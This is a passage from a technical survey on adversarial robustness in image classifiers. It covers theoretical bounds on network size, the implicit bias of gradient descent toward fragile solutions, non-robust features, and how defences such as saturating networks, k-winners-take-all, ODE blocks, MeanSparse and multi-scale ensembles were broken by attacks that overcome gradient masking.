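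Taken at face value, the law does not rule out a CIFAR-10 network with 1.5 million parameters, rather than 154 million, that is robust at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The law applies to data rescaled to a diameter of about 1. The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images has a diameter of √3,072, or about 55, so rescaling it shrinks the budget to about 0.009. The law allows L = 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters, and a function with that L can change by at most 0.09 over that distance, too little to turn a score of 1 negative. Real photographs fill only part of the cube, but even if they spanned just a tenth of its diameter, the change would be at most 0.9, still too little to make the score negative.

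A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a network is vulnerable, either. The constant measures the steepest slope anywhere, and a steep slope does no harm where there are no data, as with the thresholding function φ.

The right value of d is also unclear. Images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hoped that the law would hold with this smaller effective dimension. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. In a calculation they call highly speculative, they assumed an effective dimension for ImageNet roughly a hundred times smaller than its number of inputs, which gave a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks at the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. Using the estimate of 40 instead, with the same 14 million images, gives 560 million, which is within that range.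 For CIFAR-10, an effective dimension of 40 would reduce the requirement from 154 million parameters to 2 million.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, removed the isoperimetry assumption, which is the hardest to check. For any distribution on a bounded space, they proved a lower bound of order √(N/p), without the factor of d. This bound falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, and Wu and colleagues suggest that about as many parameters as images may be enough. The stronger law still holds for isoperimetric data, but anyone who wants to apply its factor of d to photographs has to show that photographs satisfy isoperimetry, at least approximately.

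They also proved a bound of order N^(1/d) that holds for models of any size, and concluded that too much data can make a smooth fit impossible. In practice, this bound does not constrain image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004, and it would take about 10^925 images to reach 2.

### From training images to new ones

The law of robustness concerns how well a function fits its training data. Bubeck and Sellke described its connection with robustness on new data as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses. Suppose the label noise has a variance of 0.04 and a function fits the training data with a squared error of 0.01. If no permitted perturbation changes the function's output by more than 0.05, its worst-case training error is at most (√0.01 + 0.05)² = 0.0225. Its expected error on new data is at least 0.04, because the noise is unpredictable.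 Memorising noise therefore guarantees a gap of at least 0.0175 between robust training and test error.

More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from gaps of this kind. Over all smooth functions, the bound is still of order N^(1/d). Over only those with a small robust error, it also depends on the size of the perturbation. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so a designer cannot use the result to decide how large to make a network. The result is also limited to squared error, and the paper has no experiments.

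Li and colleagues proved that keeping robust error low on new data can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when the classes are well separated and a linear function can distinguish them.

Their proof starts with a grid that has K positions along each of d − 1 axes. Each of the K^(d−1) grid points gets a label of +1 or −1, in any pattern. The last coordinate records the label as a tiny shift above or below 1/2, so a linear classifier that uses only this coordinate is always right. But an attacker can erase the shift, so a robust network must determine the label from the position on the grid. A family of networks that can do this for every pattern needs a VC dimension of about K^(d−1). The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, this dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so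 the number of parameters must be exponential in d, even if a small share of errors is allowed.

With the dimension and class separation of CIFAR-10, K would be 4 and the grid would have about 10^1,849 points. But the bound is a worst-case result, meaning that for any network size below it, there is some labelling that no network of that size can fit robustly. Most labellings have no pattern that a network could exploit, but some are easy. For example, a few ReLU units would be enough if the label depended on a single grid coordinate. Photographs of cats and dogs do not resemble randomly labelled grid points, and Li and colleagues warn, about a simpler version of the theorem, that real data may have structure that makes robust classification feasible.

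One such structure is low dimension. Li and colleagues show that if the images lie on a k-dimensional surface, or manifold, a network of size roughly exponential in k is enough, and that some datasets still need exponential size. These bounds are too far apart to give a useful estimate for CIFAR-10. If k were 40, the lower bound would be less than one parameter and the upper bound more than 10^114.

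Lack of data can prevent robustness even when a network is large enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a construction much like Li's, with the corners of a hypercube in place of the grid. For 50,000 training examples, the construction would have 23 dimensions. The first 22 give 2^22, or about 4.2 million, corners with arbitrary labels, and the last again records the label in a shift small enough for an adversary to erase. A table with 4.2 million entries would classify every point robustly, so size is no obstacle. But 50,000 examples reveal the labels of at most 1.2% of the corners, and any learning method can only guess the rest. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all labellings, is therefore below 51%, even though it can reach 100% clean accuracy by learning to read the last coordinate.

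They found signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10. When they removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet a standard network trained on what was left reached about 85% clean accuracy. Much of the useful information is therefore in small variations that an attacker can alter. The 16 directions with the most variance account for about 72% of the variance, but a network trained on those alone reached only about 43% accuracy on test images.

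Li and colleagues conjectured that robust accuracy on new images is low because of limits on what practical networks can represent. Prach and Lampert found evidence against this for CIFAR-10 with its current training set. They trained networks whose layers keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, and these fitted the training set robustly. One had nearly perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for ℓ2 perturbations of length 1, twice the usual limit, but did much worse on test images. Doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy for smaller perturbations. They conclude that capacity is not currently the limiting factor, though they expect that training sets many times larger would benefit from larger networks.

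## Does ordinary training find robust functions?

When a robust function and a fragile one have the same training loss, which one gradient descent finds depends on its implicit bias, a training method's tendency to favor some solutions over others. Most theorems about this bias concern networks with a single hidden layer.

### Random and nearly random weights

Networks are usually vulnerable before training begins. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves this for ReLU networks with independent Gaussian weights. If the depth is fixed and the layers are wide enough, a single step along the gradient very probably flips the sign of the output. The ratio of the step's length to the input's length is at most of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

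The reason is the same as for a linear model. Suppose f(x) = w·x, where the weights are random with a typical size of 1/√d and the input has length √d. Most of the terms cancel, so the output is typically about 1. The gradient is w, whose length is also about 1, so a step of length about 1 is enough to bring the output to zero. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the input's length. In a ReLU network the gradient changes as units switch on and off, and most of the proof shows that too few units switch near x to change the gradient much.

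The constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth, so the guarantee weakens for deeper networks. If the depth instead grows as a suitable power of d, the random network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples but cannot tell images apart. Bartlett and colleagues leave open how sensitivity changes between these two extremes.

Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, extended the result to networks of any width and to almost any activation function used in practice. They needed the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. In an exception they give, the activation function is ReLU(t − 1) and the input is much shorter than √d. Every hidden unit then receives a value well below 1 and outputs zero, so a small perturbation changes nothing. Random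 nonlinear layers therefore give no protection unless the inputs fall where the activation function is flat.

Very wide networks can fit their training data while their weights hardly move, which theorists call lazy training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with one hidden layer of m units, where each unit's weight vector stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its starting point. It proves that, for d-dimensional inputs of length 1, a perturbation of order 1/√d can flip the prediction of every such network. Adversarial training therefore cannot help if it keeps the weights within that distance.

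Their experiments used MNIST images of 0s and 1s, scaled to length 1. They trained the networks adversarially and limited how far the weights could move from their initial values. With 1,000 hidden units and a movement limit of 0.32, robust accuracy under PGD dropped sharply at a perturbation of about 5/√d, which is 0.18 for full-size images. With the perturbation fixed at 0.2 and the limit raised slightly above 25/√m, or 0.79 for 1,000 units, the networks withstood PGD completely. The initial weight vectors have a length of about 28, so moving them by less than 3% of that length was enough to withstand PGD on this easy task.

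### The bias towards small weights

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can lower the loss further by scaling up the network's scores. The weights then grow without limit, and only their direction settles. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had shown that this direction is a stationary point of the problem of minimizing the sum of the squared weights while giving every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class.

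In a linear model, solving this problem puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the training data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that in a ReLU network it can do the opposite. In their simplest example there are d training points, each of length √d and at right angles to all the others, half in each class. Two networks with one hidden unit per point both give every point a score of exactly 1 for its class:

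| | Network with thresholds | Network without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Output of unit j | ReLU(2x_j·x/d − 1) | ReLU(x_j·x/d) |
| Value entering the ReLU at x_j | 1 | 1 |
| Value entering the ReLU at any other training point | −1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases, per unit | about 2 | about 1 |
| Perturbation that flips a prediction, for d = 3,072 | at least 27.7 | 2.8 |

In the first network, an attacker has to move a point by √d/2 before any other unit switches on. In the second, every other unit is already at its threshold for switching on. A perturbation that moves the point slightly towards every point of the opposite class activates d/2 units at once. Each changes the score by only 4/d, but together they change it by 2, from 1 to −1.

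The thresholds make the first network robust, as they do in the thresholding function φ. But they add to the sum of squared weights without improving the score of any training point, so the optimisation problem that governs the end of training favours the second network.

Vardi and colleagues proved that the weakness is general in this setting. If the training points are nearly orthogonal and both classes are well represented, every stationary point is vulnerable to a perturbation of order √(d/n), where n is the number of training points, even though there is always a robust network that only perturbations of order √d can fool. One such small perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, fools every network that training might reach, whatever its width, on all the training points.

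This theorem covers only training points, and it requires fewer of them than input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. The trained network then classifies new examples almost perfectly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. Yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips nearly all its predictions, while a network with one thresholded unit per cluster resists perturbations of up to √d/8. The trained network is sensitive to the directions of all k clusters at once, much like a linear classifier. Nearest-neighbour classification would be more robust if the clusters were tight.

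### Changing the labels or the activation function

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent from very small initial weights in a similar setting. They proved that each hidden unit's weights approach the average of the cluster centres in one class. A single unit then responds to every cluster in its class, so an attacker can weaken its response to all of them by shifting the input in the direction opposite to that average.

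They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent this. If the training labels give each example's cluster (one of k) and not just its class, gradient descent learns one cluster centre per unit, and the resulting two-class classifier resists perturbations of order √d. A fragile network can fit these labels just as well, so the robustness also depends on gradient descent's implicit bias, which is harmful when there are only two labels.

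To test the idea on photographs, Li, Pan and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. A network trained on the ten original labels and then used to predict the group was more robust to PGD than one trained on the two group labels. However, the ordinary network at the bottom of the RobustBench table was also trained on all ten labels, and its robust accuracy is 0%. If averaging explains that network's weakness, the network must be averaging patterns within each class, which CIFAR-10 does not label.

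Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the activation function. Each of their units computes

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Suppose one class contains six clusters with orthogonal centres. A unit pointing along their average has a cosine of 1/√6 with each centre, so with p = 3 its output is a sixth of an ordinary ReLU's. A unit pointing at one centre has no such reduction on that cluster, and early in training the units turn towards single centres.

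The change also makes each unit less sensitive to small inputs. Suppose an attacker raises the value entering many units from 0 to 0.1. Each ReLU then outputs 0.1, but with p = 3 each unit of length 1 outputs only 0.001. With ten clusters whose centres have length 1, the network of averages fails at a perturbation of about 0.32, while the network of separate centres fails at about 0.71.

Min and Vidal proved these robustness figures for idealised networks and conjectured that training produces such networks. They proved only that the early stage of training moves networks towards this form, on a simplified dataset, and supported the rest of the conjecture with experiments. Li, Pan and colleagues later proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks with the output weights fixed.

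On MNIST, Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones. Larger values of p gave higher robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy. The units did not learn individual digits, though the theory might suggest they would. When p is very large, nearly every unit outputs almost zero and passes back almost no gradient, so training stalls. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had suspected such a conflict between ease of training and robustness, but here moderately more nonlinearity improved robustness before the conflict became serious.

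### How far the theorems reach

All of these results on training concern one hidden layer, and their conditions are severe. With the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10 they become:

| Result | Condition | Value for d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24) | At least 230 million and at most 960, which is impossible |
| Vardi and colleagues | At most (d + 1)/3 training points, if exactly orthogonal | 1,024 points |
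| Frei and colleagues | Number of clusters limited by their spread and overlap | 9 clusters, if exactly orthogonal and very tight |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | d at least of order k^10 | 2 clusters |

The first and last rows omit unknown constants, which could change the values greatly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and photographs are not orthogonal to one another, so none of the theorems applies to an ordinary image classifier.

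The predictions hold in some experiments that break these conditions. Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 random points (about 31,600 for 1,000 inputs). At least 92% of the points had nearly the smallest score in the training set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped all of those. Li, Pan and colleagues found averaging with ten clusters and 3,072 inputs, although the theorem requires roughly ten billion inputs for that many clusters. The conditions are probably stricter than necessary, but both experiments used synthetic data, and Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10^−30, far past the normal stopping point.

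### Feature purification

In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li studied what ordinary training adds to a network's hidden weights and what adversarial training removes. They assumed that each input is a combination of a few patterns (about k) from a dictionary of d orthogonal patterns, plus noise, and that the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths.

A linear classifier must give weight to all d patterns, so an attacker can change its prediction by adding a little of every pattern. For inputs of length about 1, this takes a perturbation of order 1/√d. A better classifier measures each pattern separately and ignores any weaker than about half the smallest strength at which a pattern really occurs. It resists perturbations of nearly 1/√k. With d = 10,000 and k = 27, the two perturbation sizes are about 0.01 and 0.19.

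Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on unaltered inputs, comes close to the better classifier. Many of its units develop a large weight on a single pattern. But each gradient step also adds to the units' weights a small amount of the direction that best matches the labels on average, and that direction contains every pattern. Each unit therefore accumulates small weights on thousands of other patterns. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small weights a dense mixture.

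The mixture has little effect on ordinary inputs because they contain few patterns. Suppose each of the mixture's weights has size k/d, close to the largest the theorem allows. With the numbers above, the mixture adds about 0.003 to the value entering a unit on a typical input, while an attack of length 0.19 along the mixture adds about 0.05. An attack that does this to many units at once changes the prediction.

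In this setting, clean accuracy is almost perfect and robust accuracy is almost zero, even with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights. Overfitting, which is Tanay and Griffin's explanation, therefore cannot account for the low robust accuracy. The attack depends only on the data, so it also works on separately trained networks.

Allen-Zhu and Li then proved that adversarial training, starting from this network, removes most of the dense mixture and keeps the main pattern in each unit. The final network resists every perturbation of the same length, even though the training examples come from a one-step attack. They also proved that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or lazily trained version of their network can be robust on this data. This is the clearest theoretical support for Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's claim, because the nonlinear network becomes robust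 by setting weak signals to zero. But the proof fixes the output weights and raises the thresholds on a preset schedule, so it does not show that gradient descent would find suitable thresholds.

Allen-Zhu and Li compared the hidden weights of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The ResNet-34's clean accuracy fell from more than 80% to more than 65%, while its robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%. For most neurons, the cosine between the old and new weights was roughly 0.8 or more, whereas the cosine between the weights of different neurons was below about 0.2. Adversarial training had evidently kept much of what ordinary training learned. But a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, which is a larger change than "purifying a small part" of each feature suggests.

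### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features in photographs, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns alongside the features people rely on.

They tested this by making new training sets from CIFAR-10. For the robust dataset, they took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until both produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer. They gave the altered image the training image's label. The altered image should contain only the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness, even though the training included no adversarial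 examples. Training on a second dataset, built in the same way from an ordinary network, gave good clean accuracy but no such robustness.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on adversarial examples. They used PGD to perturb each image until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it with that class. A slightly altered picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", so nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. They then tested the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 95% for a network trained on the original data.

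In a stricter version, every image of one class had the same target class. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have scored below the 10% expected from guessing. The new network scored about 44%, so it must have learned features from the perturbations that also applied to real photographs. This also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since different networks can learn the same non-robust features from the same data.

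The finding fits the theories of averaging and dense mixtures, in which the attacker also exploits directions that carry real information about the class. If the data alone made networks vulnerable, fixing this would require changing the data or the training objective. In the cluster models, however, a robust classifier can be just as accurate on the same data, and a different activation function may be enough for training to find it.

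*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenged how useful non-robust features are. These features worked well in supervised classification but poorly in methods that learn from unlabelled images, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Robust features were useful in both. The paper therefore describes non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. It also found that networks trained on robust datasets were largely non-robust when tested with AutoAttack, which weakens the claim that removing non-robust features from the data is enough to make a network robust.

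Some adversarial examples may not involve features of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. A new network could learn nothing about real photographs from such perturbations, so the accuracies of 63% and 44% show that bugs cannot be the whole explanation. Those figures do not show how many of the perturbations were bugs, because a network can learn from the useful examples in a training set even if many others are uninformative.

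## Have architectures built to resist attack worked?

Because ordinary training tends to find fragile functions, several groups have tried to build resistance into the network, using an unusual activation function, a penalty that makes its layers less sensitive to their inputs, or an added component. The RBF networks that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested were an early example. Most later designs looked robust in their inventors' tests, usually because of gradient masking, but lost nearly all of the reported gain under stronger attacks.

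### The deep contractive network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first trained an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, to turn adversarial MNIST digits back into the originals. Placed in front of a classifier, the autoencoder removed at least 90% of the errors that the attack had caused. However, the two together form a longer network, and that network could be fooled with smaller changes than the classifier alone. For one convolutional network, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

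Gu and Rigazio concluded that the whole network should be trained so that small changes to a training image barely change its output. Their deep contractive network adds a penalty to the loss based on how steeply each layer's output changes with that layer's input. Penalizing the slope of the entire network would be more direct, but it required too much computation.

In tests on four networks, Gu and Rigazio's penalty raised the average distortion needed to fool the network by 8% to 27%. The largest increase was from 0.084 to 0.107, on a network whose test error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. The attack still succeeded on every image. Training with random noise gave much of the same benefit. On another network, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, while the penalty raised it to 0.102. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that these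 tests used only an early attack and that much stronger ones followed. Gu and Rigazio blamed the training objective more than the network's structure.

### Gradient masking

A network with masked gradients still has adversarial examples, but attacks that follow the gradient can't find them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, illustrated this with a staircase function,

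h(x) = ⌈cx⌉ / c,

which rounds x up to the next multiple of 1/c. Suppose that c = 10 and that a model labels a single pixel "light" if h(x) − 0.55 is positive and "dark" otherwise.

| Pixel value x | h(x) | Gradient | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.5 | 0 | dark |
| 0.48 | 0.5 | 0 | dark |
| 0.52 | 0.6 | 0 | light |
| 0.58 | 0.6 | 0 | light |

The gradient is zero everywhere except at the edges of the steps, where it is undefined. PGD starting at 0.48 therefore stays there, although a move of 0.04 would change the label. In one dimension, a random starting point might land on the next step, but in an image with thousands of pixel values, random changes mostly cancel out.

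The thresholding function φ also has zero gradient on black-and-white digits, but its flat regions extend as far as the attacker can move. The staircase's steps are only 0.1 wide, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can cross two or three of them. With c = 255, the staircase does not alter a stored image, because every pixel already has one of 256 levels. Placing it in front of a fragile network would reduce the gradient to zero but leave every prediction on stored images unchanged, including the wrong ones.

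In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described a simple way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the network forwards with the staircase in place, but computes the gradient as if h(x) were x, which has a slope of 1. In the example, the attack then moves the pixel upwards until the label changes.

They also dealt with two other causes of masking. If a defence changes its input at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). A very long computation in the defence may make the gradient tiny or enormous, but the attacker can sometimes rewrite the problem to avoid that computation.

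"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to 9% or less, while the seventh kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

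Several signs can reveal gradient masking without requiring a new attack. One-step attacks may succeed more often than attacks with many steps, or black-box attacks more often than white-box ones. A larger perturbation budget may not make an attack more successful, and even an unlimited budget may leave some images correctly classified. Random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks found none.

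### Saturating networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, drew on the branches of biological neurons, which often behave more like switches than devices that add up their inputs. They trained networks with a penalty that pushes each unit into a flat part of its activation function. The S-shaped sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), is flat where its output is near 0 or 1.

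On MNIST, Nayebi and Ganguli's penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy against the fast gradient sign method (ε = 0.25) from 5.62% to 98.45%, compared with 83.83% for adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Nayebi and Ganguli also reported resistance to attacks with many steps.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied the following month in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own version of the saturated sigmoid network, which kept 96.6% accuracy under the same attack. But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so the attack returned those images unchanged.

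Rounding can produce such zeros. If a unit's input is 20, its sigmoid output differs from 1 by about two billionths. The single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning rounds the output to exactly 1, so the slope σ(1 − σ) becomes 0. Dividing the input by ten gives an output of 0.88 and a slope of about 0.1. Brendel and Bethge reduced the sigmoids' inputs in this way only while computing the gradient, then tested the resulting perturbations on the original saturated network. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. An attack using a similar adjustment reduced a saturated ReLU network's accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

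A one-step attack was enough to break both replicas. But the replicas were built without Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so it is not certain that the same attack would break the original networks.

### k-winners-take-all

Some designers masked gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated". They replaced ReLU with an activation function that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (3, 2.01, 2, 0.5) become (3, 2.01, 0, 0). Raising the third value by 0.02 changes the result to (3, 0, 2.02, 0), so the next layer receives input from a different unit.

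In a wide layer, such jumps are so dense that almost any perturbation crosses one. Xiao and colleagues argued that the jumps hinder training much less than they hinder attacks, because different images activate largely different units and the loss averages over many images. They also expected BPDA to fail, since an attacker would have to approximate every layer and the errors would accumulate.

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031, an 18-layer network with the new activation function and ordinary training had 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 50.7% with the new function and 43.6% with ReLU, but accuracy on clean images was lower with the new function, at 78.9% compared with 83.5%.

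Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including this one. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the successful attack used PGD with 400 steps and estimated the gradient by averaging. Averaging over nearby points can recover the overall trend of a function with many small jumps. For example, the staircase h is flat between jumps, but overall it rises by about 0.1 for every 0.1 that x rises.

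RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 0.16% from that test for an adversarially trained 18-layer network. For a different network with the same activation function, it lists 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under the best known attack, which combined one gradient attack with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

The 0.16% figure is far below the 43.6% that Xiao and colleagues measured for adversarial training with ReLU. The new activation function apparently spoiled the adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the attack used in training cannot reliably find adversarial examples, the network does not learn to resist stronger attacks. They found that combining adversarial training with a new defence was, in several cases, less robust than adversarial training alone.

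All thirteen defences had appeared at leading conferences. Known techniques were enough to break them, and in most cases the attacks reduced the defended network's accuracy to that of an undefended baseline.

### Components added to robust networks

Two later designs add a component to a network that is already adversarially trained. Their gains were smaller and more believable than those of saturation, but neither survived on RobustBench:

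| Added component | Base network | With component, under AutoAttack | With component, best-known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used a layer that solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dz/dt = f(z). A conventional network first turns the image into a list of features, z(0). The ODE layer then evolves them until time T, and a final layer turns the result into class scores.

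An equilibrium is a point where f is zero. It is Lyapunov-stable, in the sense used here, if small disturbances die away. For example, if dz/dt = −(z − z*), a point that starts at distance 1 from z* is only e^−5, or about 0.007, away by time 5. Kang and colleagues trained f to have stable equilibria near the features of the training images, and fixed the final layer's weights to keep the classes far apart.

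The argument applies only to small disturbances in the features. The ordinary network before the ODE layer may turn an attacker's tiny change to the image into a large change in the features. If the features land in the region around another class's equilibrium, the ODE layer will pull them towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues proved that functions with a stable equilibrium in each class exist under certain conditions, but not that the region around each equilibrium is large enough to contain every change the attacker is allowed to make.

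Adding the block to one adversarially trained network raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%. The results of the individual attacks were already a reason to doubt this gain. On the original network, the strongest gradient attack left 53.70% of images correctly classified, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 59.12%. With the block, Square Attack became the stronger of the two, leaving 62.21% correctly classified compared with 64.15% for the strongest gradient attack.

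In an experiment on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a network without adversarial training had 4.33% accuracy under AutoAttack at T = 6 and 78.80% at T = 8. Its accuracy under Square Attack alone hardly changed. This pattern also looks like gradient masking, because running the equation for longer shrinks the gradient as well as the disturbance.

Kang and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 version with adversarial examples computed on a network without ODEs. This transfer attack reduced accuracy to 34%, compared with 55.59% under a direct PGD attack, and they acknowledged that masking might explain the difference. RobustBench's lower figure also came from a transfer attack. Adversarial examples computed on the base network, together with AutoAttack, reduced accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

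Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed MeanSparse, which is closer to the thresholding function φ. It goes before each activation function in a trained network and replaces any value within α standard deviations of its channel's average with that average. A channel is the set of outputs from one filter, and α is typically about 0.2. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

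Suppose a channel has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With α = 0.2, any value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1. If an attacker moves a value from 1 to 1.08, the output stays at 1. But moving it from 1.08 to 1.12 changes the output from 1 to 1.12, so an input change of 0.04 causes an output change of 0.12. Unlike φ, the function jumps at each edge of its flat region.

Amini and colleagues acknowledged that MeanSparse masks gradients and ran two tests to see whether this explained the gain. On an 18-layer network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. This is weak evidence, because Square Attack was much less effective against the base network than gradient attacks, which reduced its accuracy to 49.12%. Their second test was an adaptive attack that discouraged changes MeanSparse would block. Accuracy under this attack was 53.56% with MeanSparse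 and 51.56% for the base network. However, the attack used gradients that were zero wherever a value was in a flat region. When RobustBench's evaluation replaced these gradients using BPDA, the advantage disappeared.

These figures are all upper bounds, so they remove the evidence that either component helps but don't prove that it makes a network less robust. Amini and colleagues also tried MeanSparse on a network with ordinary training, and the network's accuracy was at most 0.03% at a budget of 4/255.

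Gradient masking can explain small gains in measured robustness as well as large ones. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure how much of it a network has.

### Multi-scale self-ensembles

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported the most ambitious result for a design that does not need adversarial training. Inspired by the small movements of the human eye, they gave the network four copies of each image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, all with random noise and small random shifts. They also attached classifiers to several intermediate layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on earlier layers often still label it a dog.

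A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' scores. It first subtracts each classifier's highest score from all of that classifier's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest of the classifiers' adjusted scores and takes a middling score, such as the third highest. This prevents one overconfident classifier from determining the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, or 78% and 51% with some adversarial training. Attacks on the network also produced images that people could recognise as the target class. They took this as further support for the network's robustness, since attacks on adversarially trained networks often do the same.

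Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and attacked 100 test images with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
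| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments to the loss and number of steps | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the search for the perturbation. All the final figures are for the original network, with CrossMax in place. Zhang and colleagues point out that the recognisable images were poor evidence of robustness, because a network can have interpretable gradients and still be fragile.

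Fort found that a bug in the first version of the evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large. The corrected results cover only the published version of the defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger models or the adversarially trained ones.

### Structure that might still help

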